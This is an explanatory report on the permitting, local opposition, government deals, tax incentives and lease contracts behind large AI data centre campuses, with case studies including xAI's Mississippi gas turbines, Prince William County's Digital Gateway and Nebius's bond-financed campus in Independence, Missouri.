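| Permission | Who grants it | How they decide | Usual time |
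|---|---|---|---|
| Rezoning, sometimes after a change to the county's long-term land plan | Elected county or city board | By vote | Several months to more than two years |
| Site plan and building permits | Local planning and building staff | By fixed rule | A few months per phase |
| Air permit | State or local environmental agency | By fixed rule | A few months for a small source, seven months or more for a large one |
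| Water and wastewater | Water utility, and the state for wells or discharges into rivers | By contract or fixed rule | Months, or longer where water is scarce |
| Federal environmental review | The federal agency involved | By fixed procedure | Up to one year for a short review, two for a full one |

Federal review applies only when a federal agency has a decision to make, such as leasing public land or letting a developer fill wetlands. Most campuses on private land can avoid a full review.

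Officials applying fixed rules must approve any project that meets the published standards, but elected members voting on a project can refuse one that meets every standard because they think it is wrong for the place. Land already zoned for data centres is therefore worth more to a developer, because the project doesn't need a vote.

Residents have begun to press for votes. In September 2026 the supervisors of Prince William County, Virginia, voted unanimously to end automatic approvals for data centres, according to Lewis's *Prince William County board unanimously votes to end automatic data center approvals*.

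### The air permit

Under the Clean Air Act, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets air quality standards and each state writes a plan to meet them. The plan must be at least as strict as the federal template. Once the EPA approves it, the plan is enforceable in federal court, as the environmental law group Earthjustice explains in a court brief. Residents can therefore sue over a plant that the state regulator has allowed.

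How strict a permit is depends on the site's potential to emit, meaning the most it could release in a year at full output, or less if a permit legally limits it. In areas that meet air quality standards, a site usually counts as a major source if it could emit 250 tons a year of a pollutant such as nitrogen oxides, or 100 tons in some listed industries, including many steam power plants. In areas that don't meet the standards, the threshold is 100 tons or less, and as low as 10 in the worst smog areas. The owner of a major source must get a permit before building it and install the best available pollution controls. In areas that meet the standards, this is a Prevention of Significant Deterioration (PSD) permit, and the agency has a year to decide once the application is complete.

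These thresholds explain why data centres use diesel generators only as backup. A large diesel generator of the usual type may emit up to 6.4 grams of nitrogen oxides and unburnt fuel per kilowatt-hour. For 1 GW of them, one hour at full load gives:

1,000,000 kWh × 6.4 g = 6.4 tonnes, or about 7 US tons

The generators would reach the 250-ton threshold after about 35 hours and would emit about 62,000 tons if they ran all year. Engines with the best exhaust treatment emit about a tenth as much but would still reach the threshold in two weeks. Developers therefore usually accept a legal cap on running hours, which keeps the site's potential to emit below the threshold. Federal rules let owners run emergency generators for as long as an emergency lasts, but for only 100 hours a year for testing and maintenance.

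A source can also avoid these permits if it is mobile. Federal rules treat a portable engine as "nonroad", like the engine in a bulldozer, if it stays at one location for no more than 12 months in a row. If another engine replaces it and does the same job, the time both engines spend there counts toward the limit, so an owner can't get another 12 months by swapping machines. The dispute over xAI's plant in Southaven, Mississippi, is mainly about whether the exemption covers a power plant made of trailer-mounted turbines.

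### The turbines in Memphis and Southaven

The dispute began at xAI's first Colossus data centre in Memphis. In spring 2025, lawyers at the Southern Environmental Law Center counted as many as 35 gas turbines there in aerial photographs. The county health department had treated the turbines as temporary. In July 2025 the county issued a permit for 15 turbines. The civil rights organisation NAACP and a local group appealed, but the county's air pollution board dismissed the appeal as moot in December, by six votes to one.

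By then xAI was repeating the approach across the state line in Mississippi, through a subsidiary called MZX Tech, to power Colossus 2. Mississippi's environmental regulator wrote to the company in July 2025 that its turbines would need no air permit if they stayed on their trailers and each ran for less than 12 months. The first turbine arrived on 1 August. *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines* (Rozier, 2026) reports that the number grew from 18 that month to 46 in May 2026 and 69 by July. The regulator told reporters in May that xAI did not have to notify it when adding turbines.

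"Mobile" is a loose term for these turbines, which each weigh more than 200,000 pounds and are 100 feet long, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's summary of the plaintiffs' account. Their expected outputs in the state's inventory add up to 1.7 GW. Colossus 2 needed about 1.3 GW of facility power in mid-June, assuming a peak PUE of 1.4, so the turbines could in principle have run the whole site.

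The company also applied for a permanent plant, and in March 2026, after a process of about seven months, the state approved a PSD permit for 41 turbines totalling 1.2 GW. The NAACP (2026) objected that the board held the hearing on an election day, nearly three hours from the affected neighbourhoods. Public opposition had little legal weight because the board was applying emission standards.

#### The lawsuits

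The NAACP and its Mississippi branch gave notice of their claims on 13 February 2026 and sued on 14 April. The complaint covers 27 turbines installed between August and December 2025. *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*, by their lawyers at Earthjustice, puts the turbines' potential emissions at more than 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, nearly seven times the 250-ton threshold, and 19 tons of formaldehyde, which causes cancer. The plant is half a mile from homes. *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*, in Tom's Hardware, gives a headline figure of more than 5,000 tons, which probably reflects the larger number of turbines that xAI installed later.

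On 6 May the NAACP asked the court to halt the unpermitted turbines while the case continued. In June local residents filed a separate proposed class action over noise (Law360, *XAI, SpaceX Sued Over Data Center Plant's 'Intrusive' Noises*).

On 15 June the Justice Department asked to join the case and dismiss it, citing national security and its own authority over enforcement, according to the timeline in The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026). Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026) reported that Mississippi's governor, Tate Reeves, and a senior Pentagon official also supported dismissal.

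State regulators settled with the company on 30 July. In the Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality's *Agreed Order* (2026), both sides agreed the turbines had not broken state rules. The order barred the company from adding turbines after 15 July and required 56 of the 69 to stop within 12 months of their arrival. Because deliveries for the permanent plant were late, the other 13, which have better pollution controls, may run until 31 December 2026, up to five months past the original limit. Environmental groups told the Memphis Flyer that the deal allowed illegal pollution for another year.

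If the company has kept to the schedule, 58 temporary turbines remain in early December. Another 16 must stop by the end of the month, and the last of the other 42 by 14 July 2027. Those 42 have a combined output of 1.2 GW, the same as the permanent plant that will replace them.

Two October rulings in the NAACP's lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines went against xAI, which SpaceX acquired in February, according to Campbell (2026), *SpaceXAI says it will take a year to fully remove unpermitted gas*. On 19 October Judge Debra Brown let the government join the case but held that it could not end the suit on its own. On 30 October she refused the company's request to dismiss it. *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026) reports her finding that the plant is not a mobile source under the federal rules that Mississippi's plan adopts. The regulator had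 told the company that it was, but the judge said the court was not bound by that view.

The ruling removes xAI's main defence unless a higher court reverses it. Judge Brown has not decided what the company owes, and Earthjustice's list of rulings up to 30 October includes no decision on the request to halt the turbines. The company's reliance on a letter from its regulator may still reduce any penalty.

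A fine may matter less to the company than an order to switch off the turbines. The NAACP seeks up to $124,426 a day for each violation. If the court counted each of the 27 turbines as a separate violation, the maximum would be $3.4 million a day, or $1.2 billion a year. At a peak PUE of 1.4, the turbines' 495 MW supports about 350 MW of computers, which would earn about $4 billion a year at the rate Microsoft pays Nebius. The cost of running the computers would absorb much of that revenue, but courts rarely impose the maximum penalty.

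### How much opposition there is

Data Center Watch, a research project of the company 10a Labs, publishes the most widely quoted count of contested projects. Its *Q1 2026* report lists at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion that local opposition blocked or delayed that quarter, roughly as much as in all of 2025. *Grassroots groups blocked 75 data center projects worth $130 billion* (Stan, 2026) reports that the number of active opposition groups more than doubled, to 833 in 49 states. In the second quarter, the count of projects fell to 45, worth $68 billion, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

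These totals are good evidence that opposition is widespread, but they are a poor measure of how much computing capacity the country has lost. They combine cancelled projects with delayed ones, and a delay may last two months or five years. A blocked developer may also build in the next county. Some projects were speculative and would have failed anyway.

The dollar values are also hard to interpret. At $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, $130 billion would pay for 3.4 GW. If the developers announced only construction costs, about $12 billion per gigawatt, the same sum would represent nearly 11 GW.

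A moratorium is a temporary halt to new approvals, usually while officials write new rules. Data Center Watch found proposals for statewide moratoriums in 14 states in early 2026, from both parties. Maine came within one House vote of becoming the first state to adopt one. Local moratoriums are easier to pass, and they matter more to a developer with a site in a county that adopts one than to the industry as a whole.

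#### The November 2026 elections

On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, including bans and moratoriums, and the industry lost 40 of them (Williams, 2026, *Voters Reject Data Centers In 40 Of 41 Ballot Measures*). Electricity costs and local control were among voters' main concerns, according to *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026).

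The result overstates how uniform opinion is, because measures mostly reach the ballot in places where opponents have organised. Definitions also affect the count. Redbud Consulting's tracker, *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), includes any measure whose question is itself about data centres, including advisory votes. It classes each answer as "restrict" or "allow", so a "yes" to a ban and a "no" to a rezoning both count as "restrict".

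TechRadar's *59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community* reports a poll suggesting that a clear majority oppose them, though the result is far from the near-unanimous ballot results. The poll asked a general question about "your community", so it can't show how people would vote on a particular site with a particular tax payment attached.

State elections may matter more than the local measures. Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect of Texas, had called for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions, according to *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026). A statewide halt in Texas would affect far more planned capacity than all 41 local votes. But she proposed it as a challenge to the sitting governor and may not pursue it in office.

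### What residents object to and how developers reply

Residents most often object to higher electricity bills, pollution, noise, water use and the loss of open land. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, adds that Black environmental organisers had fought data centre projects for years before the November votes.

Pollution and noise affect a small number of people. Floodlight's *Mississippi regulators greenlight xAI’s Southaven power plant despite strong public opposition* describes Krystal Polk, who has asthma and gave up her plan to retire to a family home across the street from the turbines. The company replied that it was spending millions of dollars on sound walls, silencers and quieter turbines. Such measures can reduce the harm, but a developer will have a stronger case if it installs them before starting up than if it adds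 them after a year of complaints.

Developers can also respond to complaints about water use by installing air-cooled chillers, but the fans can add to the noise, another source of complaints.

Residents also object to secrecy in the approval process. Developers often ask local officials to sign nondisclosure agreements that hide the company's name, and sometimes its expected water and power use, until late in the process. This helps developers buy adjoining land, but residents can't judge a project's effects without those figures, and they tend to distrust officials who withheld them. A developer could keep its name secret while it buys land and still publish its water, power and noise figures well before the vote.

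Developers' strongest argument is usually property tax revenue, since a campus contains billions of dollars of equipment and needs few public services. The revenue is large for a rural county, unless the county has waived most of it through tax breaks.

### A project that failed and one that went ahead

Digital Gateway was a plan for 22 million square feet of data centres on about 2,100 acres beside Manassas National Battlefield Park in Prince William County. All Virginia News' *Failed Digital Gateway data center project changed Northern Virginia’s future* (2026) traces it to late 2020, when landowners who wanted to sell approached members of the county board. In June 2021 the county accepted an application to change its land plan, and it approved the change in November 2022. An outgoing board approved the rezonings in December 2023.

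Supporters of the data centres planned in Prince William County, Virginia, expected hundreds of millions of dollars in tax revenue. Opponents objected to large buildings beside a battlefield, and to new substations and power lines in a rural area. The state's Court of Appeals voided the rezonings on the narrower ground that the county had not given proper public notice, but it left the land plan in place. In July 2026 QTS, one of the two developers, withdrew its appeal to Virginia's Supreme Court and ended its project (Soisson, 2026, *QTS drops appeal, ending plans for massive Prince William County data center*).

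The developers lost their approval because of a mistake over public notice. They could have applied again with proper notice, but the board's politics had changed and they could no longer win it back. Days after QTS withdrew, the supervisors unanimously rejected another campus of nearly 2,000 acres, according to WTOP's *Prince William Co. supervisors deny 2,000-acre Dulles South data center plans* (2026).

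Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, had an easier path. The village had already assembled land and borrowed heavily for roads and water pipes for a Foxconn factory that never reached its planned size. Property taxes from Microsoft's campus offered a way to repay that debt, and most of the site uses closed-loop cooling, which recirculates water. But the nearby city of Racine, which supplies the water, released its forecast of the campus's water use only after an environmental group sued. The forecast was about 8.4 million gallons a year, roughly what 80 American households use, so publishing it earlier would probably have helped Microsoft.

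The site seems to have mattered more than the company. In October 2025 Microsoft dropped a second proposal in Caledonia, a few miles from Mount Pleasant, after residents opposed rezoning 244 acres. It had offered similar technology and tax revenue in the same county, but Caledonia, unlike Mount Pleasant, had no abandoned industrial project to replace.

A developer without such a site can offer a community benefit agreement, a contract that promises local payments and limits on the project. In Saline Township, Michigan, the board refused in September 2025 to rezone farmland for a 1.4 GW campus that OpenAI and Oracle planned to use. The landowners and the developer, Related Digital, sued, arguing that the township was unlawfully excluding a legitimate use of land. The township settled within weeks in return for limits on noise and water use and about $14 million for fire services, farmland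 preservation and a community fund.

The township had little bargaining power because it risked losing the lawsuit and getting nothing. At $27.1 billion per gigawatt of facility power, the campus would cost about $38 billion, so the payments are less than 0.04% of its cost. If a developer forgoes about $920 million a month for each gigawatt of idle chips, it could offer ten times the township's payments and still spend less than it would lose from a month's delay.

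## What developers ask of governments, and what governments ask back

Saline Township could ask Related Digital only for payments and limits, because its only power was over zoning. State and national governments have more to offer and can ask for more in return. They play six roles, and a large project may need them to play several.

| Role | What the government controls | A deal |
|---|---|---|
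| Landlord | Public land | The US Energy Department is leasing part of a former uranium plant at Portsmouth, Ohio, to an affiliate of SB Energy |
| Permitting authority | Whether and when building can start | SB Energy entered the Portsmouth data centre in FAST-41, which gives projects a public timetable for their federal permits |
| Source of subsidy | Taxes and grants | Independence, Missouri, gave the neocloud Nebius $6.6 billion in tax breaks |
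| Lender or guarantor | Cheap credit | The Energy Department lent $26.5 billion to Georgia Power and Alabama Power |
| Customer | Public spending on AI | The Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to OpenAI in June 2025 and to Anthropic, Google and xAI in July |
| Gatekeeper | Chip exports and foreign investment | In November 2025 the US Commerce Department let the Abu Dhabi company G42 buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or their equivalent |

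Federal credit mostly reaches data centres through their utilities. According to the Department of Energy's *Powering America's AI Future*, the loans in Georgia and Alabama will help add more than 16 GW of supply, or up to $1,700 of lending per kilowatt. In October 2025 the department guaranteed a $1.6 billion loan to the utility group AEP for rebuilding transmission lines. The government matters less as a customer. The four Pentagon contracts are together worth at most $800 million, less than a tenth of the annual cost of owning and running a 1 GW site.

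### Federal land

On 14 January 2025 President Biden ordered the Defense and Energy departments to each look for at least three sites that companies could lease for frontier AI data centres. The order, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), set a goal of having the sites permitted by the end of 2025 and running by the end of 2027. Developers would pay for everything, including new clean power to match what they used.

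President Trump revoked that order on 23 July 2025. Its replacement, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), kept the offer of federal land and dropped the clean-power condition. It applies to projects that add more than 100 MW of load or commit at least $500 million, among others. It also directed the Commerce Department to arrange financial support, which could include loans, guarantees, grants, tax incentives and agreements to buy a project's output. Federal aid can require an environmental review, but agencies are now to presume that none is needed if the aid is less than half of a project's cost, which for a $38 billion campus means less than $19 billion.

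The Energy Department listed 16 possible sites in 2025, according to Newsday (2026). By August 2026 it was focusing on leases at two of them, Paducah, Kentucky, and Portsmouth. It had requested and received proposals for Oak Ridge, Tennessee, but turned them down for the time being, according to Pounds in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*.

In August 2026 OpenAI signed 17 leases at Portsmouth for about 8 GW of IT power, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's SB Energy Warrants Are Valued at $5.5 Billion*. Officials held a groundbreaking ceremony in March, but construction has barely begun. *Route 23, Ohio*, an investor newsletter from Cape Fear Advisors (2026), describes satellite images from late October and early November that show cleared land near the first two buildings and no foundations. SB Energy plans to open the campus in phases from 2028 to 2032.

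On top of the rent, SB Energy promised to pay for a faster clean-up of the old uranium plant, $4.2 billion of new transmission, and a $40 million community benefits agreement, according to a fact sheet from the Department of Energy (2026). The campus will also cut its power use or supply backup power in emergencies.

Portsmouth's weak point is its power supply. The plan in the same fact sheet relies on $33.3 billion of Japanese money, promised under a trade agreement, for 9.2 GW of gas plants. That is about $3,600 per kilowatt, well above the $2,000 to $2,500 that large gas plants have recently cost. But SB Energy told investors in its stock-market filing that it had no agreement, binding or non-binding, with any government body on funding or building the plants. It described them as neither financed nor under construction as of 19 November. By the test for a usable site, Portsmouth has land,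 a tenant and some spare transmission capacity left by the uranium plant, but most of its 10 GW power supply is still only planned.

Paducah is at an earlier stage. In July 2026 the Department of Energy chose the investor Brookfield to develop a 1.8 GW campus and NextEra Energy to build 2 GW of gas generation and up to 2.6 GW of batteries. *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) names no AI developer as tenant and gives 2031 as the completion date. It values the project at more than $100 billion, or $56 billion per gigawatt, so the figure may include chips bought at the higher prices Nvidia expects.

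Neither Portsmouth nor Paducah will meet Biden's 2027 target. Land is a tiny part of a campus's cost, so developers are drawn to federal sites by the old transmission lines and the chance to avoid local zoning. The Trump administration is using the land partly to get round local opposition, according to SEJ's *Trump Admin Is Repurposing Federal Land for A.I. Data Centers* (2026). But projects on federal land still need state approvals. Ohio's siting board must approve the gas plants at Portsmouth, and Kentucky's utility regulator must approve the power contract at Paducah.

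Local governments keep some leverage too, through taxes. On 18 November 2026 the commissioners of Pike County, where Portsmouth stands, approved a non-binding term sheet that negotiators had finished at 1:30 that morning, as Salley (2026), in *Finalized at 1:30 a.m., approved the same day*, reported. Under the terms published by Pike County (2026), each building would be exempt from property tax for 15 years. In return the company would make $120 million in early payments and then pay about $5.4 million a year for each operating building:

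$120 million + 17 buildings × 15 years × $5.41 million = $1.5 billion

The county would also get a guaranteed $100 to 150 million a year to replace lost sales tax once all 17 buildings are running, though the conditions are still under discussion. Together the annual payments would come to at most $242 million, or about 0.4% of the roughly $68 billion a year that 8 GW of computers cost to own and run. If SB Energy builds only five buildings, the county would receive payments only for those five.

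### Tax breaks and the Independence bonds

States and localities compete for campuses mainly with two tax breaks. A sales-tax exemption covers construction materials and, in many states, the chips. Exempting the $26 billion of computing equipment in a 1 GW site saves $260 million for each percentage point of sales tax, and the owner saves again whenever it replaces the chips. A property-tax abatement reduces the yearly tax on buildings and sometimes on equipment.

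In Missouri a company can get both through a bond. Chapter 100 of the state's laws lets a city issue bonds for a private project, and the City of Independence describes the procedure in its guide to the Nebius campus:

1. The city approves a plan and authorises bonds up to a set amount.
2. The company transfers the legal title to its land, buildings and equipment to the city.
3. The city leases everything back to the company, which pays enough rent to cover the bonds.
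4. Because cities don't tax property they own, the usual taxes disappear, and the company makes smaller "payments in lieu of taxes" under the contract.

The company, or a business it controls, usually buys the bonds, so its rent comes back as repayment. When the bonds expire, the company normally recovers the title for a token sum. The city therefore lends nothing, and Independence doesn't owe the bondholders if Nebius fails.

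On 2 March 2026 the Independence council voted 5 to 2 for up to $150.6 billion of these bonds, according to Ingram's (2026). Nebius said the campus could reach 1.2 GW. At a peak PUE of 1.4, that leaves 0.86 GW for the computers and implies a cost of about $33 billion, less than a quarter of the bond limit. The $150.6 billion caps the value of property that can enter the scheme, and probably allows for many years of replacement chips. After about $10 billion for construction, it would cover six sets of chips at today's prices.

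Ledonne, in *Independence approves hyperscale AI data center, issues $150 billion in bonds*, reported that Nebius would receive $6.6 billion in tax breaks and make $651 million in payments over 20 years, which fits the 90% abatement described by KCUR (2026). Ledonne compared the payments, more than $30 million a year, with the city's general fund of about $85 million, but most of the money will not go to the city. The Beacon (2026) quoted a projection of nearly half a billion dollars for the local school district. If that covers the same 20 years, around $150 million, or $7.5 million a year, would be left for the city and any other recipients.

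Nebius's campus will have about 130 permanent jobs and 1,200 construction jobs, according to Parameter, so the $6.6 billion in tax breaks comes to about $50 million per permanent job. Nebius says it probably wouldn't build there without them. If that is true, the city would never have collected the $6.6 billion anyway.

The deal therefore turns on how likely Nebius was to go elsewhere. Call that probability p, and the normal tax bill T. With the abatement, the public collects 0.1 × T. Without it, the public collects T if Nebius comes anyway, which has a probability of 1 − p. The abatement raises more money only if:

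0.1 × T > (1 − p) × T, or p > 0.9

So the abatement pays for itself only if there was more than a 90% chance of losing the project without it. This calculation leaves out wages, which favour the deal, and public costs, which count against it. It also assumes that Nebius would have refused a smaller abatement.

Estimates of how often incentives decide where companies invest vary widely. Virginia's legislative audit commission, JLARC, estimated in 2019 that 90% of the data centre investment that used the state's sales-tax exemption would not have come without it. Economist Timothy Bartik's 2018 review of studies of business incentives in general found that they decide between 2 and 25% of location choices. Data centres have more choice of location than most businesses because distance to users matters little, which supports a high figure. But power is now so scarce that a developer is unlikely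 to abandon a site that can supply a gigawatt for lack of an incentive, and Virginia's estimate predates that scarcity.

Studies have found that the cost of data centre tax exemptions has grown quickly. Good Jobs First, a research group critical of corporate subsidies, found in *Cloudy with a Loss of Spending Control* (2025) that at least ten states were each losing more than $100 million a year to these exemptions. Texas had raised its estimate for one year from $130 million to $1 billion. JLARC's *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024) put Virginia's exemption at $928 million in the 2023 financial year and estimated that the state recovered 48 cents in revenue for each dollar it gave up. JLARC also credited the industry with about 74,000 jobs in Virginia, but most came from construction, and a typical finished building employed about 50 people.

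Even with the jobs and payments, these deals divide local officials. In October 2026, commissioners in Lowndes County, Alabama, voted three to two to approve a 20-year tax abatement for an Nvidia-backed data centre (Everett, 2026, *Lowndes County Commission approves 20-year tax abatement for Nvidia-backed data center*). In Independence, residents sued to stop the Nebius project. The court set a hearing for 22 October on their request for a temporary halt and on the defendants' motion to dismiss (Peters, 2026, *Hearing set for October 22 on temporary restraining order*).

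### What AI developers lobby for

Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025), published the same month as Trump's order, estimated that the American AI industry would need at least 50 GW by 2028. Anthropic expected a single frontier training run to need a 2 GW data centre in 2027 and a 5 GW one in 2028. With a handful of companies competing, training alone would need 20 to 25 GW. Construction could take two years, so Anthropic concluded that developers needed their approvals by 2026.

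It asked the government to:

- lease Defense and Energy department land so that projects could skip state and local zoning;
- review the environmental effects of data centres once as a group, instead of site by site;
- use federal powers to build transmission lines without long state reviews, and if necessary require utilities to connect projects vital to national security;
- offer loans and guarantees to makers of turbines and grid equipment, and build up reserves of both.

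Trump's order covered much of the first two requests. The forecast for single sites now looks too early. The largest campus had about 1.2 GW of IT power in late November 2026, and the largest Epoch AI projects for 2028 in its ranking has about 2.3 GW. Portsmouth, the best-known plan above 5 GW, will only begin to open that year.

OpenAI asked for more direct help in an October 2025 letter to the White House science office. It proposed that the US build 100 GW of new power capacity a year, and that Congress extend a 35% tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres, servers and grid equipment. At that rate, the credit on a $38 billion campus would be worth up to $13 billion. OpenAI also favoured grants, loans and loan guarantees for manufacturers in the supply chain.

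The dispute over a federal guarantee began on 5 November 2025, when OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said at a Wall Street Journal event that a government "backstop" could help finance AI chips. A guarantee would let OpenAI borrow more cheaply, but taxpayers would bear part of the loss if it couldn't repay. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, said the next day that there would be no federal bailout for AI. Friar withdrew the word, and chief executive Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI did not have or want government guarantees for its data centres. He said the company had discussed guarantees only for chip factories.

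Altman's distinction between chip factories and data centres is valid, since a chip factory serves many customers and a data centre mainly serves one. But OpenAI still needed a guarantor, and at Portsmouth Nvidia took on that role, providing credit support for the first 4.25 GW of IT power, according to Kirkland & Ellis's *Kirkland Advises SB Energy on 20-Year Lease with OpenAI* (2026).

#### Building faster while asking to slow down

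In 2026 leaders of the same companies asked governments to slow AI development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in September, and Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported him. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before developers use a much stronger model to help build the next one.

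Amodei opposes a general pause, and these measures would regulate what a company does with its computers without limiting how many data centres it may build. A company could also use a campus during the wait to serve users with its existing models. A site chosen today may not open until 2029 or later, so a developer that expects to need computing then has to start now even if it favours a slower pace.

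Critics see a commercial motive. Axios reported that Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies shape the rules to suit themselves. Companies that already have sites and chips would cope with costly rules more easily than new competitors would. The companies' arguments also conflict somewhat. Anthropic's 2025 case for faster permits rested on keeping ahead of rivals such as China, but the more computing each side builds, the harder it may be to agree on a pause.

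### What other governments offer and demand

Most countries that want frontier computing need American chips, which gives the US government influence over their data centres. In May 2025 the US and the United Arab Emirates announced a 5 GW AI campus in Abu Dhabi. G42 is building the first gigawatt, Stargate UAE, for OpenAI and Oracle to operate, and planned to open the first 200 MW in 2026. The Emirates gain computing, foreign partners and a use for their cheap energy. In return they promised to keep the chips from reaching others, and to finance data centres in the US at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE.

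In November 2025 the US approved the export of 35,000 chips to G42. At just over 100 kW for a rack of 72, they need about 50 MW, which is a quarter of the first phase and 1% of the full campus, so the US can check whether G42 is keeping its promises before it approves more.

Britain mainly offers developers help with planning and grid connections, through the AI growth zones it launched in January 2025. The first is at Culham in Oxfordshire. The government looks for sites that can get at least 500 MW of power by 2030. It has also offered cheaper electricity in Scotland and northern England, which steers data centres away from the crowded grid around London. In exchange, it expects investment and jobs in areas that have lost industry.

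The European Union offers money in return for computing time for European researchers and companies. It plans up to five "AI gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips, backed by a €20 billion fund. It would pay up to 17% of the capital cost if the host countries at least matched that. Despite the name, 100,000 chips need only about 140 to 200 MW of IT power, less than a fifth of New Carlisle's.

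### China and the Horinger campus

Under a national programme begun in 2022, China's government steers computing from the crowded east to regions with more land and cheaper power, including Inner Mongolia. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang toured data centres there in May 2026 and pressed for Chinese chips and software, according to Trivium China's *Ding Xuexiang tours data centers to push compute buildout* (2026). The host region gains investment and a buyer for its electricity, while the companies face pressure to use domestic chips.

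Huawei's campus at Horinger, near the regional capital Hohhot, shows the results. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the campus has 170 MW of IT power, 81,000 H100-equivalents and a cost of $6.4 billion. Workers began clearing the land in October 2023, the first building opened in June 2025, and a third was running by August 2026. Epoch AI expects a fourth in December and expects the campus to reach 351 MW in early 2028. Its estimates assume that only about 76% of the racks are in use, the reported rate for the wider Horinger area.

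Horinger has about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt, while Abilene has 1,240. Huawei therefore needs about 2.6 times as much power for the same computing. China can probably supply it, having added more than 400 GW of generation in 2024 by Anthropic's figures, compared with several dozen GW in the US. Chips are the harder problem. Epoch AI finds that a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory built into AI chips, limits Huawei's output now, and that the weaker performance of each chip will matter more by 2028.

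Chip supply also limits other developers in the region. The Chinese AI developer DeepSeek plans to put at least 160,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT chips in a data centre in Inner Mongolia that could eventually draw about a gigawatt. According to TechNode (2026), the schedule depends on how many chips Huawei can make. DeepSeek intends to use the chips to run its models for users, and does not currently plan to train models on them.

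## Leases and computing contracts

Many AI developers use campuses they don't own. OpenAI owns neither the buildings nor the chips at Abilene, while Meta owns both at Prometheus. The form of contract largely determines who loses money if a campus opens late, electricity prices rise, the chips age faster than expected or demand for AI falls.

### Four ways to obtain capacity

A company that owns its campus pays the whole cost, about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, and bears every risk. In return, it can change the design, swap the chips and keep the site for as long as it likes. Meta has mostly owned its campuses, but Axios' *How the currency of the AI economy actually works* reports that it is moving to a mix that relies heavily on leasing.

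Under a building lease, the landlord provides the land, power connection, building and cooling, and the tenant installs its own chips. The tenant pays a yearly rent instead of about $12 billion per gigawatt for construction, but still has to fund $26 billion of computing equipment. On 1 December 2026 Hut 8, which began as a bitcoin miner, announced such a lease with an unnamed developer of frontier AI models, according to EconoTimes' *Hut 8 Launches 200 MW AI Data Center Build-Out*.

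A company can also lease the chips. A finance company buys them and rents them to the user, usually for a few years, and the user finds a building to put them in. If the building is late, the user may owe rent on chips it can't switch on. When the lease ends, the finance company takes the chips back and bears the loss if they are worth less than it expected. Old chips have held their value lately because computing is scarce. EconoTimes reported that the rental price of an H100, a 2022 model, had risen about 41% to $3.10 an hour by 24 November 2026. A finance company that counted on such prices would lose money if the supply of chips caught up with demand.

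The last option is to buy computing by contract from a cloud company, which runs its own chips in a building it owns or rents. Axios notes that in partnership deals, AI developers usually buy reserved chips, networking and storage, not property. One price covers everything, including electricity. Microsoft's contract with Nebius, at about $11.6 million per megawatt a year, is an example. A customer that reserves capacity normally pays for it even if it goes unused.

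The table shows who usually bears each risk, though individual contracts differ. The "user" is the company that needs the computing.

| | Own the campus | Lease a building | Lease the chips | Buy computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of the building | User | Landlord | User or its landlord | Cloud company or its landlord |
| Owner of the chips | User | User | Finance company | Cloud company |
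| Late opening | User | Landlord loses rent, user loses time | User, which may owe rent on idle chips | Cloud company loses sales, user loses time |
| Higher power prices | User | User | User | Cloud company, unless the contract passes them on |
| Ageing chips | User | User | User until the lease ends, then finance company | User until the contract ends, then cloud company |
| Falling demand | User | User until the lease ends, then landlord | User until the lease ends, then finance company | User until the contract ends, then cloud company |

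A cloud company that rents its buildings can owe rent for years after its customers' contracts end. TechRadar's *Oracle reportedly signs major huge cloud data center deals* quotes a filing in which Oracle said its upcoming leases would run 15 to 19 years, whereas Microsoft's computing contract with Nebius lasts five. A company that rented a gigawatt building for 15 years and sold its computing for five would still owe ten years of rent, or about $20 billion at $2 million per megawatt a year.

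Some contracts mix these forms. Oracle told investors that in many of its large AI contracts, the customer either prepays for the chips or buys them and supplies them to Oracle. In June, Oracle (2026) put the total for such hardware at $75 billion. A customer that supplies its own chips takes on the risk that they age, and Oracle acts more like a landlord. A customer that prepays leaves that risk with Oracle but could lose its money if Oracle fails to deliver.

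A contract protects a landlord only if the tenant can pay. When a tenant's finances are weak, landlords often want a backstop, such as the one Google gave for an earlier Hut 8 lease.

### The terms of a data centre lease

The base term, the period for which the tenant must pay, runs from 10 to 20 years in recent deals. An 18-year term covers three sets of chips if the tenant replaces them every six years, so the tenant is betting that it will still need the power and space long after its first chips are obsolete.

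Renewal options let the tenant stay longer at a price the two sides agree now. They account for the largest numbers in the announcements. Hut 8's new lease is worth $7.2 billion over 18 years, but $21.3 billion if the tenant takes both of its 10-year renewals. The rent rises by 3% a year, so if R is the first year's rent, the total over N years is:

total = R × (1.03ᴺ − 1) ÷ 0.03

For $7.2 billion over 18 years, the first-year rent R is about $307 million. Over 38 years the formula gives $21.3 billion, so the larger figure assumes that the 3% increases continue. In November, the site developer Applied Digital announced a lease worth $5.4 billion over 18 years, or $12.7 billion over 33. Those totals also fit a 3% annual increase.

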